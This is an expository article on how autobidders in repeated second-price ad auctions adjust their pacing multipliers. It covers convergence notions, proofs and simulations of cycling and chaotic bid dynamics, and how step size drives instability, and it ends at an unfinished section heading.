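# When automated bidders in repeated auctions do not settle: theory, evidence and consequences for auction design

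## How automated bidders adjust their bids, and what convergence means

Online platforms sell most of their advertising space by auction. When someone opens a page or types a search, the platform auctions an impression, which is the chance to show that person an ad. A campaign may enter thousands or millions of these auctions, too many to bid in by hand, so the advertiser states a goal, such as a daily budget or a maximum average cost per sale, and uses an autobidder, software that sets the bids to meet that goal. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes such software as near-universal on mature advertising platforms.

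Auction theory usually predicts outcomes from an equilibrium, a set of bids where no bidder would gain by changing only its own. Each autobidder raises or lowers its bids in response to its own recent results, which depend on what every other autobidder is doing at the same time, rather than computing an equilibrium. The bids sometimes settle at an equilibrium and sometimes cycle or keep changing without ever repeating. If they don't settle, a forecast of revenue or efficiency based on the equilibrium may describe a state that the market never reaches.

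### The auction and its payment rules

The highest bid wins in both common auction formats. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction. If the bids are $5, $3 and $1, the winner pays $5 in a first-price auction and $3 in a second-price auction.

In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does. A bidder that cares only about value minus payment therefore cannot do better than bidding exactly what the impression is worth to it. A lower bid risks losing a profitable impression, and a higher one risks winning at a loss. Economists call an auction with this property truthful. A first-price auction is not truthful, because a bidder that bids its full value makes no profit when it wins. It must bid below its value to profit, and how far below depends on its rivals.

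Both formats are in use. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019 (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*). LinkedIn and X run repeated second-price auctions (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026, *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*).

### Three kinds of bidder

The bidder in economics textbooks is a profit maximiser, which maximises the sum of v − p over the impressions it wins. Here v is the value of an impression to the bidder (for instance, the predicted chance of a sale times what the sale is worth), and p is the payment.

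A bidder with a budget must also keep its total payments within some amount B. This links its auctions, because money spent in one is not available for later ones. Such a bidder may aim to maximize its profit or the total value it can buy within the budget.

A value maximiser with a return target tries to win as much total value as possible, provided that this value is at least τ times the money it spends. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an advertiser who wants as many purchases as possible at no more than $2 each, so τ is half a purchase per dollar. Leftover money is worth nothing to this bidder, which looks odd to an economist, and Paes Leme and colleagues concede that there is no agreed explanation for why the goal is so widespread. They suggest three reasons: advertisers can check the result, because total spend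 and total sales are visible, whereas a claim to have maximised profit is hard to verify from outside; the goal allows a rough comparison between channels such as search and television; and firms already judge their marketing departments by this kind of return.

In the formulas below, every value has been divided by τ, so the target is met when total value is at least total payment. The slack is total value minus total payment. A profit maximiser maximises the slack, while a value maximiser only has to keep it from going negative.

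Efficiency also has to be measured differently when bidders are constrained. A bidder may value an impression at $100 but have a budget of only $1, and counting the full $100 would let a bidder who can pay very little dominate the total. Liquid welfare instead counts the most that bidders would be willing and able to pay for what they were allocated. For each bidder, this is the smaller of its budget and the value it won, with that value divided by τ if the bidder has a return target. The bidder in this example contributes $1. Revenue can never exceed liquid welfare, and the two are equal when every bidder has either spent its full budget or only just met its return target.

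### Why one multiplier is enough

Under the second-price rule, an autobidder needs to make only about one decision to bid in a million auctions. If rivals' bids are fixed, each impression has a fixed price, the highest rival bid. A constrained bidder should buy impressions in descending order of value per dollar until it reaches its constraint. It can do this by bidding m × v on every impression, where v is the impression's value and m is the same for all of them. It then wins wherever the price is below m × v, which means wherever value per dollar is above 1/m. The factor m is called the pacing multiplier, and bidding this way is called multiplicative pacing.

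*Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the budget case with a bidder that values each impression at $5 and has $10 to spend. If it bids $5 every time, it wins the first six auctions, worth $30 to it, and then runs out of money. If it multiplies its value by 0.4 and bids $2, it misses the expensive early impressions but can keep bidding until the end, and it wins seven auctions, worth $35, for the same $10.

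A return target pushes the other way. Paes Leme and colleagues use four items, labelled A to D here:

| Item | Value | Highest rival bid | Multiplier needed to win | Bid at 1 × value | Bid at 7/6 × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 3.50 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 5 | 5.83 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1.14 | 7 | 8.17 |
| D | 6 | 12 | 2.00 | 6 | 7.00 |

Truthful bids win A and B (the tie on B counts as a win), for a value of 8 and a payment of 7, which leaves one unit of slack. Bids of 7/6 of value also win C. The bidder overpays for C by 1, but the saving on A covers this, so total value and payment are both 15 and the bidder exactly meets its return target. Any multiplier between 8/7 and 2 gives the same result. Above 2, the bidder also wins D, pays 27 for a value of 21 and misses its target.

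A budget pulls the multiplier below 1, and a return target lifts it above 1. The optimal bids that Aggarwal and colleagues derive by linear programming follow the same pattern. A profit maximiser with a budget bids v / (1 + α), and a value maximiser with only a return target bids v × (1 + 1/α). In each case α is the shadow price of the constraint, meaning what the bidder would gain if the constraint were relaxed by a dollar.

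The result is exact when each impression is a tiny part of the whole, or when a bidder can take a fraction of an item on which it is tied. With a few large items, the best single multiplier may leave part of the budget or the slack unused.

The case for scaling bids by a single factor also depends on the auction being truthful. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) notes that in a first-price auction the best strategy may be an arbitrarily complicated mapping from values to bids. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (2023) proposes that a bidder that can work out the best one-off bid for any given value scale the value first, then work out the best bid for the scaled value. Many bidders still scale their first-price bids by a single factor, and Gaitonde and colleagues give a practical reason. Values vary mostly with click predictions that the platform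 does not share, so software outside the platform can supply only one number, which the platform then multiplies by its own prediction.

### The feedback rule

The right multiplier depends on rivals' bids and on impressions that have not yet arrived, so the autobidder has to find it by trial, observing an error and correcting for it. The error is the slack for a return target, and planned minus actual spend per auction for a budget. A positive error means the autobidder can bid higher.

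The additive update adds a multiple of the error to the pacing multiplier:

m(next) = m + η × error

The multiplicative update changes the multiplier by a percentage:

m(next) = m × exp(η × error)

Here η is the step size, which sets how strongly the bidder reacts to one observed error. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studies both formulas for return targets, with a floor at zero for the additive one. Both formulas belong to mirror descent, a standard family of optimisation methods.

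In the four-item example, with η = 0.1 and a starting multiplier of 1, the slack is 1, so the additive update raises the multiplier to 1.1. That is still too low to win C, so the slack remains 1 and the next update raises the multiplier to 1.2. The bidder now wins C, the slack falls to zero and the multiplier stops changing. The multiplicative update raises the multiplier from 1 to 1.105 and then to 1.221, where it stops with the same three items won.

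The additive and multiplicative updates are nearly the same when the multiplier is near 1, but they differ more as it moves away from 1. An error of 1 always adds 0.1 under the additive update, which is half of a multiplier of 0.2 and a fiftieth of a multiplier of 5. Under the multiplicative update, the same error raises any multiplier by 10.5%, so the steps grow with the bids.

Two terms invite confusion here. *Multiplicative pacing* describes the bid: value times one factor. *Multiplicative update* describes how that factor changes. A bidder can have the former without the latter, and the best-studied budget algorithm is an example. Gaitonde and colleagues, following earlier work by Balseiro and Gur, set the bid to v / (1 + μ) and adjust μ additively:

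μ(next) = μ − η × (planned spend − actual spend)

with μ kept between zero and a ceiling. (They call μ itself the pacing multiplier, although a larger μ means lower bids. In the terms used here the pacing multiplier is 1 / (1 + μ).) Suppose the plan is 10 cents per auction, η is 0.5 per dollar and μ starts at zero. The bidder wins an impression for 30 cents, so μ rises to 0.1 and the next bid is about 91% of value. It loses that auction and spends nothing, μ falls back to 0.05, and the following bid is about 95% of value.

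### One bidder against fixed rivals, and several at once

If rivals keep their bids fixed, the best multiplier is easy to find. Raising a multiplier that is already above 1 can only add impressions that cost more than they are worth, so slack falls as the multiplier rises. The best multiplier is therefore the highest one at which slack is not negative, and a feedback rule with a small enough step size will find it.

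All this relied on fixed prices, but prices change when rivals adapt. Conitzer and colleagues point out that, when bidders have budgets, a rival lowering its multiplier can move a bidder's own multiplier in either direction. The bidder may win impressions that the rival used to win, spend more and have to lower its multiplier. Or, if the rival had been setting the price on impressions the bidder was already winning, the bidder pays less and can raise its multiplier. Either adjustment changes prices for the other bidders, who then adjust in turn. Anagnostides and colleagues describe each autobidder as chasing a moving target, and even with only three value maximisers the adjustments can continue for ever.

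An unconstrained profit maximiser in a second-price auction does best by bidding its value whatever the other bidders do, so it doesn't need to adjust when they change their bids. A budget or return target makes a bidder's best multiplier depend on the other bidders' multipliers.

The natural resting point for bidders with budgets is a pacing equilibrium, which Conitzer and colleagues introduced. Afiouni and Kroer state it as four conditions on the multipliers and the allocation:

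1. Only the highest bid on an item, or bids tied for highest, can win any of it.
2. Every item with a positive bid sells in full.
3. No bidder spends more than its budget.
4. A bidder that spends less than its budget has a multiplier of 1.

The last condition rules out scaling bids down needlessly. Without it, a market in which everyone bid a hundredth of their value and spent almost nothing could count as an equilibrium.

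A small market from Conitzer and colleagues meets all four. Bidder 1 values the first item at 1 and the second at 1/2, and has a budget of 1/2. Bidder 2 values them at 1/2 and 1/8 and has no budget limit. With a multiplier of 1/2 for bidder 1 and 1 for bidder 2, both bid 1/2 on the first item. Bidder 1 wins three quarters of that item for 3/8 and all of the second for 1/8, which uses up its budget exactly. If each item stands for thousands of similar impressions, a share of three quarters means winning three in four of them.

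For value maximisers with return targets, the corresponding resting point is a set of multipliers at which every bidder's slack is zero, so the feedback rule does not change any multiplier.

Conitzer and colleagues prove that every market of the kind they study has at least one pacing equilibrium, but bidders may not find it. In one of their examples, with three bidders and six auctions, each bidder in turn switches to its best multiplier given the others, and after five rounds all the multipliers are back where they began. Calculating an equilibrium and starting there may not be practical either, because in second-price markets the computation is PPAD-hard. This means it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which no fast general method is known.

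### What it means to converge

Papers in this field use "convergence" and related terms for different things. The strictest sense, last-iterate convergence, requires the bids themselves to settle. A weaker sense requires only that their average over time settles or, more generally, the frequency with which each combination of bids has occurred.

Low regret is a statement about performance. Regret is the gap between what a bidder obtained and the best it could have obtained in hindsight against the same rival bids, usually with one fixed bid or multiplier. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, write it over T rounds as

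R(T) = (total payoff of the best fixed action) − (total payoff obtained)

and an algorithm is "no-regret" if R(T)/T goes to zero as T grows.

If the bids settle, we can infer that their average settles at the same place. The four-item example alone is enough to show that the other inferences all fail.

If a bidder's multiplier alternates forever between 0.9 and 2.1, its average settles at 1.5 but the bids never do. At a constant multiplier of 1.5, the bidder would win A, B and C and exactly meet its target. Instead, it wins only A at 0.9, for a slack of 1, and all four items at 2.1, for a slack of −6. Its slack averages −2.5, so it falls well short of its target.

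In the next case, the multiplier stays fixed at 0.7. The bids and their average have settled, but the bidder wins only A, for a value of 3 per round when it could have had 15. Its regret grows by 12 every round.

Finally, if the multiplier drifts between 1.2 and 1.9, the bidder wins A, B and C every time, so its regret is zero, but its bids do not settle. If the multiplier stays longer and longer at each end of the range before turning back, their average does not settle either.

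A bidder can meet its constraint on average whether or not its bids settle, as Paes Leme and colleagues explain. When the additive update runs in very small steps, the multiplier changes at a rate equal to the slack. The average slack up to time T is therefore the net change in the multiplier divided by T. If the multiplier stays between 0 and some bound M, that average cannot exceed M/T in size, however much the multiplier moves. An advertiser who checks only the monthly return would see the target met whether the bids were steady or cycling.

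When all the bidders have low regret, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint bids in which no bidder would gain by committing in advance to one fixed bid. Bichler and colleagues caution that many patterns can qualify, including some with bids that no sensible bidder would choose. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) makes the same distinction between this result and last-iterate convergence, which concerns what bidders do in a late round.

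Budgets make it harder to choose a benchmark for regret. A bidder cannot know whether to spend now or save for cheaper impressions later, and if rivals' bids can change arbitrarily, either choice may turn out badly. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) recounts that this dilemma makes vanishing regret against the best fixed multiplier impossible in such settings. Gaitonde and colleagues therefore compare the bidder with a "perfect pacing sequence", the multipliers that would make expected spending equal the planned amount in every round. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) uses a similar benchmark for bidders that also have a return target. These benchmarks coincide with the best fixed multiplier or bid when rivals' bids come from a fixed distribution. If rivals are adapting too, the benchmarks change with the market, and a bidder can do well against them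 while prices swing.

When bidders have no budgets, low regret also guarantees that they jointly obtain a fixed share of the best possible welfare in several auction formats. Gaitonde and colleagues show that with budgets, low regret guarantees no fixed share of liquid welfare.

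## Proofs that bidders with return targets can cycle or become chaotic

None of these guarantees rules out bids that keep changing forever. Proofs and simulations show that the bids of value maximisers with return targets can do so even when nothing else in the market changes, and that three bidders are enough for a cycle.

Paes Leme and colleagues study the additive update in the limit of very small steps, where it becomes a differential equation:

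dm_i/dt = U_i(m)

Here m_i is bidder i's pacing multiplier, m is the vector of all bidders' multipliers, and U_i is bidder i's slack. The auctions are second-price, the same items are for sale at every moment, and each bidder knows its values exactly.

With a large step size, a bidder can overshoot the right multiplier even when its rivals' bids are fixed, so swings might only reflect a badly chosen step size. The differential equation rules out that explanation because it represents very small steps, so any lasting movement comes from the bidders' effects on one another.

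### Bidders meet their targets on average even if bids never settle

Integrating both sides of the equation from time 0 to time T, and dividing by T, gives

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ U_i(m(t)) dt = (m_i(T) − m_i(0)) / T

The left side is the bidder's average slack, so the earlier bound of M/T holds whenever the multiplier stays between 0 and M. With M = 3, the average slack is within 0.003 of zero after 1,000 units of time.

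The bound M is needed only to limit unused slack. Because a multiplier cannot fall below zero, the average slack is at least −m_i(0)/T, however high the multiplier climbs. A bidder whose multiplier starts at 2 can therefore miss its target by at most 2 in total over the run.

Paes Leme and colleagues mention that in practice many bidders instead adjust the logarithm of the multiplier, which is the small-step form of the multiplicative update. The same integration then gives an average slack of (log m_i(T) − log m_i(0))/T. The bidder still meets the target on average if the multiplier also stays away from zero.

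### Two bidders always settle

With a few items of fixed value, slack jumps whenever an item changes hands, which makes calculus hard to apply. Paes Leme and colleagues therefore work in what they call the smooth limit, where each item is a negligible part of the total. Equivalently, there can be a few items whose values vary randomly with a smooth distribution, in which case U_i is the expected slack.

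In this limit, raising a multiplier that is already above 1 always lowers the bidder's own slack. The slack also cannot be negative at a multiplier of exactly 1, so a bidder that starts at 1 or higher never drops below 1.

For two bidders and any number of items, these facts are enough to prove that every path that starts with both multipliers above 1 and stays bounded converges to an equilibrium. The two multipliers can be plotted as a point in the plane. Because each bidder's slack falls as its own multiplier rises, any small patch of starting points shrinks as it moves. A repeating loop would enclose a patch whose area stays the same, because its edge only moves along itself, so no loop can exist. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a classical result about motion in the plane, then leaves an equilibrium as the only possible destination. The argument fails with three bidders because a loop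 in three dimensions does not enclose a volume.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the bidders reach. Suppose bidder 1 values two items at 2 and 1, and bidder 2 values them at 1 and 2. While each wins its preferred item, the rival's bid sets the price, so U_1 = 2 − m_2 and U_2 = 2 − m_1. Both are zero at multipliers of (2, 2), but the gap m_1 − m_2 grows at a rate equal to its size, so any small lead widens exponentially. The bidder with the higher multiplier raises the other's price, and the other cuts its multiplier, which makes the leader's item cheaper. The market ends at (2, 1) or (1, 2), where the bidder that started slightly ahead can just afford both items, paying 3 for a value of 3.

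### Three bidders in a loop

Paes Leme and colleagues compare their three-bidder market to a game of rock-paper-scissors. Its values are:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bidder 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

As long as the multipliers are not too far apart, each bidder wins the item it values at 2, and the bidder that values the same item at 1 sets the price. Bidder 1 pays m_3 for item 1, bidder 2 pays m_1 for item 2, and bidder 3 pays m_2 for item 3.

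Suppose bidder 1 raises its multiplier above 2. Item 2 becomes more expensive, so bidder 2 misses its target and cuts its multiplier. Item 3 becomes cheaper, and bidder 3 uses the slack to raise its own multiplier. That makes item 1 more expensive, so bidder 1's original increase forces it, after a delay, to cut its multiplier. When that multiplier falls below 2, the same sequence repeats with every change reversed.

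Whether these swings die out or grow depends on the slacks:

U_1 = 2 − m_3, U_2 = 2 − m_1, U_3 = 2 − m_2

All three are zero at (2, 2, 2). Let x_i = m_i − 2 be each multiplier's distance from that point. The equations become

dx_1/dt = −x_3, dx_2/dt = −x_1, dx_3/dt = −x_2

This linear system has eigenvalues −1 and 1/2 ± 0.866i. The eigenvalue −1 makes the error fade when all three multipliers are off by the same amount. The other two govern differences between the bidders' multipliers. Their imaginary part makes these differences rotate from bidder to bidder, with a full turn every 7.3 units of time, and their positive real part makes them grow like e^(t/2).

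The growth can be checked without eigenvalues. Take a start where the three distances add up to zero, and let R² = x_1² + x_2² + x_3². Then dR²/dt = −2(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_1). Because the sum of the distances stays at zero, the right side equals R² itself, so the squared distance from (2, 2, 2) grows exponentially. Starting from (2.1, 2.0, 1.9), the exact solution runs as follows:

| Time | m_1 | m_2 | m_3 | Distance from (2, 2, 2) |
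|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.85 | 1.97 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 1.69 | 2.20 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 2.52 | 0.63 |

Near (2, 2, 2), the multiplicative update doubles every rate of change, so the bids spiral outward twice as fast.

The linear equations stop applying at about time 3.8, when bidder 3's bid on item 1 overtakes bidder 1's. Bidder 3 would then pay more than 2.5 for an item worth 1 to it, and the loss pushes its multiplier back down, which keeps the swings bounded. With fixed values, however, the two bids stay tied, and the path depends on how the auction breaks the tie. To avoid this, Paes Leme and colleagues replace each fixed value with a random one drawn from a narrow range, keeping the high values about twice the low ones. In their simulations, paths from three random starting points all approach the same loop.

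The algebra proves only that bids near the balanced point move away from it. The finding that they end up in a limit cycle comes from simulation.

### Larger rings, and rings of rings

Paes Leme and colleagues give the three-bidder market the same design as the repressilator, a synthetic gene network whose protein levels oscillate. The repressilator has three genes in a ring, each of which suppresses the next. In the bidder network, an arrow from bidder a to bidder b stands for an item that b usually wins at a price set by a.

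In their simulations of larger rings, the outcome depends on whether the number of bidders is odd or even. With five bidders the multipliers cycle, as they do with three. With four they settle at one of two stable states, in which high and low multipliers alternate around the ring.

The linear equations show why even and odd rings behave differently. In an even ring, a pattern of alternating high and low bidders reinforces itself, because each high bidder raises the price for a low one and each low bidder lowers it for a high one. This pattern grows faster than any other and does not rotate, so the bidders split into a high group and a low group and stay there. In an odd ring, the bidders cannot alternate perfectly, because at least two neighbours must both be high or both be low. Every pattern that grows in an odd ring also rotates.

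Biologists have theorems for such rings, but these do not strictly apply to auctions because they assume that a rise in one variable can only push the others down. In an auction, a rival's higher bid can also increase a bidder's slack by taking away an item on which the bidder was overpaying. Paes Leme and colleagues find that this effect is much smaller than the downward one in their rings, and the simulated behaviour still matches the theorems.

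They also join three rings of three bidders into a market of nine. The first ring puts price pressure on the second, and the second and third put pressure on each other. The simulated multipliers follow a quasi-periodic path, which combines two rhythms whose periods have an irrational ratio. The path winds around a doughnut-shaped surface and never exactly repeats. It is still fairly predictable, because a small error in the starting point does not grow exponentially as it would under chaos.

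### Cycles with a proof

The cycles described so far come from simulations. Paes Leme and colleagues also prove that autobidders can reproduce any solution of any linear system dx/dt = Ax over any finite stretch of time, up to shifting, scaling and combining the variables. Some of these solutions are exact cycles and others are quasi-periodic paths, so markets of autobidders can produce both.

Price pressure only works downwards, but a general linear system also contains variables that push each other up. The proof therefore adds variables. If x should push y up, a mirror variable equal to −x can push y down, with the same effect.

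Their worked example produces a circle with 6 bidders and 26 items. Four of the bidders form a ring like the ones above. Each of the four also wins five items that are worth 1.9 to it and cost 2, which moves the balanced point from 2 to 1.5, and two auxiliary bidders hold those prices in place. The equation for bidder 1 is dm_1/dt = 1.5 − m_4, and the others follow the same pattern around the ring. From a start at (1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 1.5) the solution is

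m_1 = 1.5 − 0.4 cos t, m_2 = 1.5 + 0.4 sin t, m_3 = 1.5 + 0.4 cos t, m_4 = 1.5 − 0.4 sin t

Every multiplier swings between 1.1 and 1.9 forever. This cycle is exact but unstable. Because a ring of four is even, the slightest push towards the alternating pattern grows and carries the bids off the circle. In odd rings, the cycles attract nearby paths, but the evidence for these cycles is numerical.

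Another construction does not need such a precise starting point. Paes Leme and colleagues build logic gates out of bidders, with a high multiplier standing for "true" and a low one for "false". A gate's output bidder always wins a cheap item, whose price depends on the input bidders, and can afford a second, overpriced item only if all the inputs are low. They prove that the market's stable equilibria correspond exactly to the consistent ways of assigning true and false to its gates. They use "stable" in a strong sense, in which each multiplier individually starts moving back after a small disturbance. Three NOT gates in a ring have no consistent assignment, because going once around the ring turns "true" into "false". The corresponding market therefore has no stable equilibrium of this kind, and in simulation its multipliers switch regularly between high and low.

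### Building blocks for chaos

Cycles and quasi-periodic paths are regular enough to forecast. Anagnostides and colleagues ask whether autobidders can also behave chaotically, meaning that tiny initial differences grow exponentially.

A market can be chaotic only if it has more than three bidders or effects other than price pressure. *Some minimal bimolecular mass-action systems with limit cycles* (2022), a paper on chemical reactions, restates a theorem by Morris Hirsch and Hal Smith that a smooth three-variable system can cycle but cannot be chaotic if each variable can only push the others down.

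Anagnostides and colleagues do not search for a chaotic market directly. They show how to build a market that imitates a system already known to be chaotic. Their method covers systems of the form

dx_i/dt = (a weighted sum of all the variables) + h_i(x_i)

where h_i can be almost any continuous curve but depends only on x_i itself. The variables must stay bounded, also when the equations change slightly. Each one is rescaled to lie between 1.1 and 1.9 and becomes the multiplier of one bidder. The range keeps every multiplier above 1, since a value maximiser gains nothing by bidding less than its value.

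**Curves.** To produce h_i, they give the bidder a large collection of small items, each worth 1 to it and each with its own reserve price p, the minimum at which the platform will sell. At a multiplier of m the bidder wins every item with a reserve price up to m, and loses p − 1 on each. If ρ(p) is the density of items at price p, raising the multiplier slightly changes the slack at the rate −(m − 1)ρ(m). Setting

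ρ(p) = −h′(p) / (p − 1)

makes the slack follow the curve h exactly, apart from a constant. For h(m) = −2m, for example, the density is 20 at a price of 1.1, where each item loses only 0.1, and about 2.2 at a price of 1.9.

A density cannot be negative, so this works only for falling curves. Any other curve must first be made to fall by subtracting a multiple of x_i, which the weighted sum then adds back. With a finite number of items, the match is approximate but can be as close as desired.

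Some variables in the weighted sum may push others up. The mirror variables from the linear proof do not work here, because they would combine variables inside the curves h_i, and the method cannot handle a curve that depends on two variables. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore give a bidder with multiplier m a partner whose multiplier, m̄, stays close to 3 − m.

The bidder and its partner compete for an item worth λ to the bidder and 1.95λ to the partner, where λ is a large number. The partner always wins it and pays λm. The partner also faces a collection of small items with density λ/(p − 1), starting at a price of 1.05, which costs it λ(m̄ − 1.05) in slack. Adding these up gives

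dm̄/dt = 1.95λ − λm − λ(m̄ − 1.05) = λ(3 − m − m̄)

The partner's multiplier rises when m and m̄ sum to less than 3 and falls when they sum to more. A large λ makes this correction fast. If the partner starts at the right value, its error stays at most on the order of (ln λ)/λ. The original bidder never wins the contested item, so the partner has no effect on that bidder.

A bidder that is meant to push another bidder up can now do so through its partner. When m rises, m̄ falls, and the other bidder pays less for the item whose price the partner sets.

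With these parts, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that for any system in their class and any positive error tolerance, some market of autobidders contains a group of multipliers whose equations of motion match the system's within that tolerance.

### Chua's circuit: what is proved and what is computed

The chaotic system they imitate is Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit from the 1980s with two capacitors, an inductor and a component called Chua's diode. Its equations are

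C₁ dx/dt = G(y − x) − g(x)

C₂ dy/dt = G(x − y) + z

L dz/dt = −y − R₀z

Here x and y are the voltages across the capacitors, z is the current through the inductor, and the other letters except g are constants. The diode's response g consists of three straight segments and depends only on x, so the circuit belongs to the class that the theorem covers. Each variable has a bidder and a partner, so there are six multipliers. At λ = 100, the simulated multipliers trace the two linked spirals that the circuit is known for.

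The theorem alone does not prove that this market is chaotic, because two systems with nearly identical equations can behave differently over time. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of a linear system at the edge of stability, which a tiny change can make unstable. Under the shadowing lemma, the paths would stay close if certain conditions held, but Chua's circuit does not meet them. The evidence for chaos therefore comes from two computations.

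Anagnostides and colleagues estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate, for the λ = 100 market. They ran the market alongside a copy shifted by 10⁻⁸. Every half unit of time, they measured how far the copy had drifted and moved it back to a distance of 10⁻⁸. Over 2,000 units of time, with the first 200 discarded, they estimated the exponent at 0.14214. At that rate, a small error doubles about every 4.9 units of time, and an error of 10⁻⁸ in a multiplier grows to 0.1 in about 113 units.

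The other computation follows Zbigniew Galias's 1997 proof for the original circuit. Galias recorded where the circuit's path crosses a fixed plane and marked two four-sided regions on it. He showed that between crossings the motion stretches and folds these regions over each other in a way that forces infinitely many repeating paths to exist, and that the number of these paths grows exponentially with their length. His proof used interval arithmetic, which bounds the rounding error at every step. Anagnostides and colleagues find the same stretching in the autobidding version but do not use interval arithmetic, so their check is strong numerical evidence, not a proof. The check also requires a λ considerably larger than 100, so it describes a different market from the one for which the exponent was computed.

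Anagnostides and colleagues call the result a proof that autobidders can be formally chaotic. For continuous time, that is somewhat too strong, because they prove only the approximate simulation. A full proof would also need a rigorous version of the second computation. There is little reason to doubt the conclusion, though, since Chua's circuit stays chaotic over a broad range of its constants. The method does not cover the Lorenz system, the best-known chaotic system, because that system's equations multiply different variables together.

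### How far these markets resemble real ones

The bidding rule itself is realistic. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* says that scaling all bids by one factor is widely used, and that the kind of feedback controller the differential equation imitates is among the most popular in practice. It also notes that platforms often tolerate small violations of return targets, whereas a campaign stops when its budget runs out. A bidder in a cycle needs this tolerance because its return is below target for part of each cycle.

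It is also reasonable to assume that all bidders use the same rule. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for autobidding software, includes a test in which all 48 advertisers run the same algorithm, because platforms sometimes switch every advertiser to a new algorithm at once.

The fixed values and perfect predictions are much less realistic. *PlatformBid* also tests how algorithms cope with promotional events that shift the whole market, and *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) lists random traffic and noisy signals among the factors that can destabilise a live campaign. Leaving all this out helps an existence proof, because only the bidders can be causing the movement, but it makes the results harder to apply to live auctions. A cycle that attracts nearby paths, such as the one in the three-bidder ring, should survive modest noise, but the circle with six bidders would not. It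 would also be hard to tell a cycle from an ordinary response to changing traffic in live data.

A more serious doubt is that these markets are thin. In the three-bidder example, a bidder's slack near the balanced point depends only on one rival's multiplier, not on its own. A real advertiser competes for many impressions priced close to its bids, so raising its multiplier immediately wins some of them at a loss. Suppose this lowers its slack by k for each unit that its own multiplier rises, and that the market still balances at (2, 2, 2). The eigenvalues become −1 − k and 1/2 − k ± 0.866i. The bids therefore spiral inward and settle once k is greater than 1/2, meaning that a bidder's own multiplier affects its slack more than half as strongly as its rival's does. For bidders with budgets, Afiouni and Kroer establish sufficient conditions for convergence, based on how spending responds to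 changes in the multipliers.

Chaos is less plausible than cycling in real advertising markets. A ring of three bidders needs only a lopsided pattern of competition to cycle, while the chaotic market needs partner bidders that react a hundred times faster than the bidders they mirror, and collections of items with carefully chosen reserve prices. The chaotic example shows that no theorem can guarantee settled or predictable bids in every second-price market with return targets, but it gives no reason to think that a typical market is chaotic.

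Some of the model's simplifications leave out sources of instability. The model has no budgets, but many real campaigns have both a budget and a return target, sometimes managed by separate systems run by different teams or companies. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* finds that when one system passes its bid to the other, the two feedback loops can become unstable even for a single bidder. Real autobidders also adjust in steps of finite size, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that chaos can occur with only two bidders and two items if the steps are large enough.

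## Multiplicative updates and step size: from stable bids to chaos

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two bidders always settle when bids change continuously. Anagnostides and colleagues study a two-bidder market where bids change in discrete steps, so any lasting movement there must come from the size of the steps.

### One formula for the whole market

Bidder 1 values the two items at v and 1, and bidder 2 values them at 1 and v, where v is greater than 1. Both start with the same multiplier, m. As in the earlier example with v = 2, each wins its preferred item at a price set by the other's bid, which is m. Each bidder therefore has a slack of v − m, both make the same adjustment, and their multipliers stay equal. Under the multiplicative update, a single formula describes the market:

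m(next) = m × exp(η(v − m))

The bids stop changing at m = v, where each bidder pays what its item is worth. Whether they get there depends on ηv. Suppose m is 1% above v. The slack is then −0.01v, and the update cuts m by about ηv percent. If ηv is below 1, m stays above v but moves closer to it. If ηv is between 1 and 2, m drops below v but still ends up closer than before. If ηv is above 2, m drops below v and ends up further away. The equilibrium is therefore stable when ηv is below 2, which for v = 2 means a step size below 1.

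A pocket calculator is enough to see what happens on either side of that threshold. With v = 2 and a starting multiplier of 1, the first six updates give:

| Step size η | Multiplier after each update | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65, 1.97, 2.00, 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | Settles quickly |
| 0.9 | 2.46, 1.63, 2.28, 1.78, 2.17, 1.86 | Settles slowly |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 | Two-step loop |
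| 1.5 | 4.48, 0.11, 1.85, 2.32, 1.44, 3.34 | No visible pattern |

With a step size of ln 3, the multiplier alternates exactly between 1 and 3. When the multiplier is 1, the slack is 1, so the update triples it. When the multiplier is 3, the slack is −1, so the update divides it by 3.

### Three steps are enough for chaos

A 1975 theorem by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke makes it possible to prove chaos with a few lines of arithmetic. It applies to any continuous formula that maps an interval to itself, provided that some path rises twice in a row and then falls back to its starting point or below. At η = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 the update multiplies m by 5^(2 − m), and one path runs

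0.0429 → 1 → 5 → 0.04

which meets the condition. The theorem then guarantees loops of every length. It also guarantees an uncountable set of starting points whose paths never settle into any loop. Any two of these paths come arbitrarily close to each other again and again, and each time they separate. Mathematicians call this Li–Yorke chaos.

One of the loops at this step size has three steps, 1.021 → 4.935 → 0.044 → 1.021. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that a three-step loop exists whenever η is at least as large as both 1 and ln(3v − 1)/(v − 1). For v = 2, this threshold is ln 5. The condition is sufficient, and chaos begins at smaller step sizes.

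### The link to fish populations

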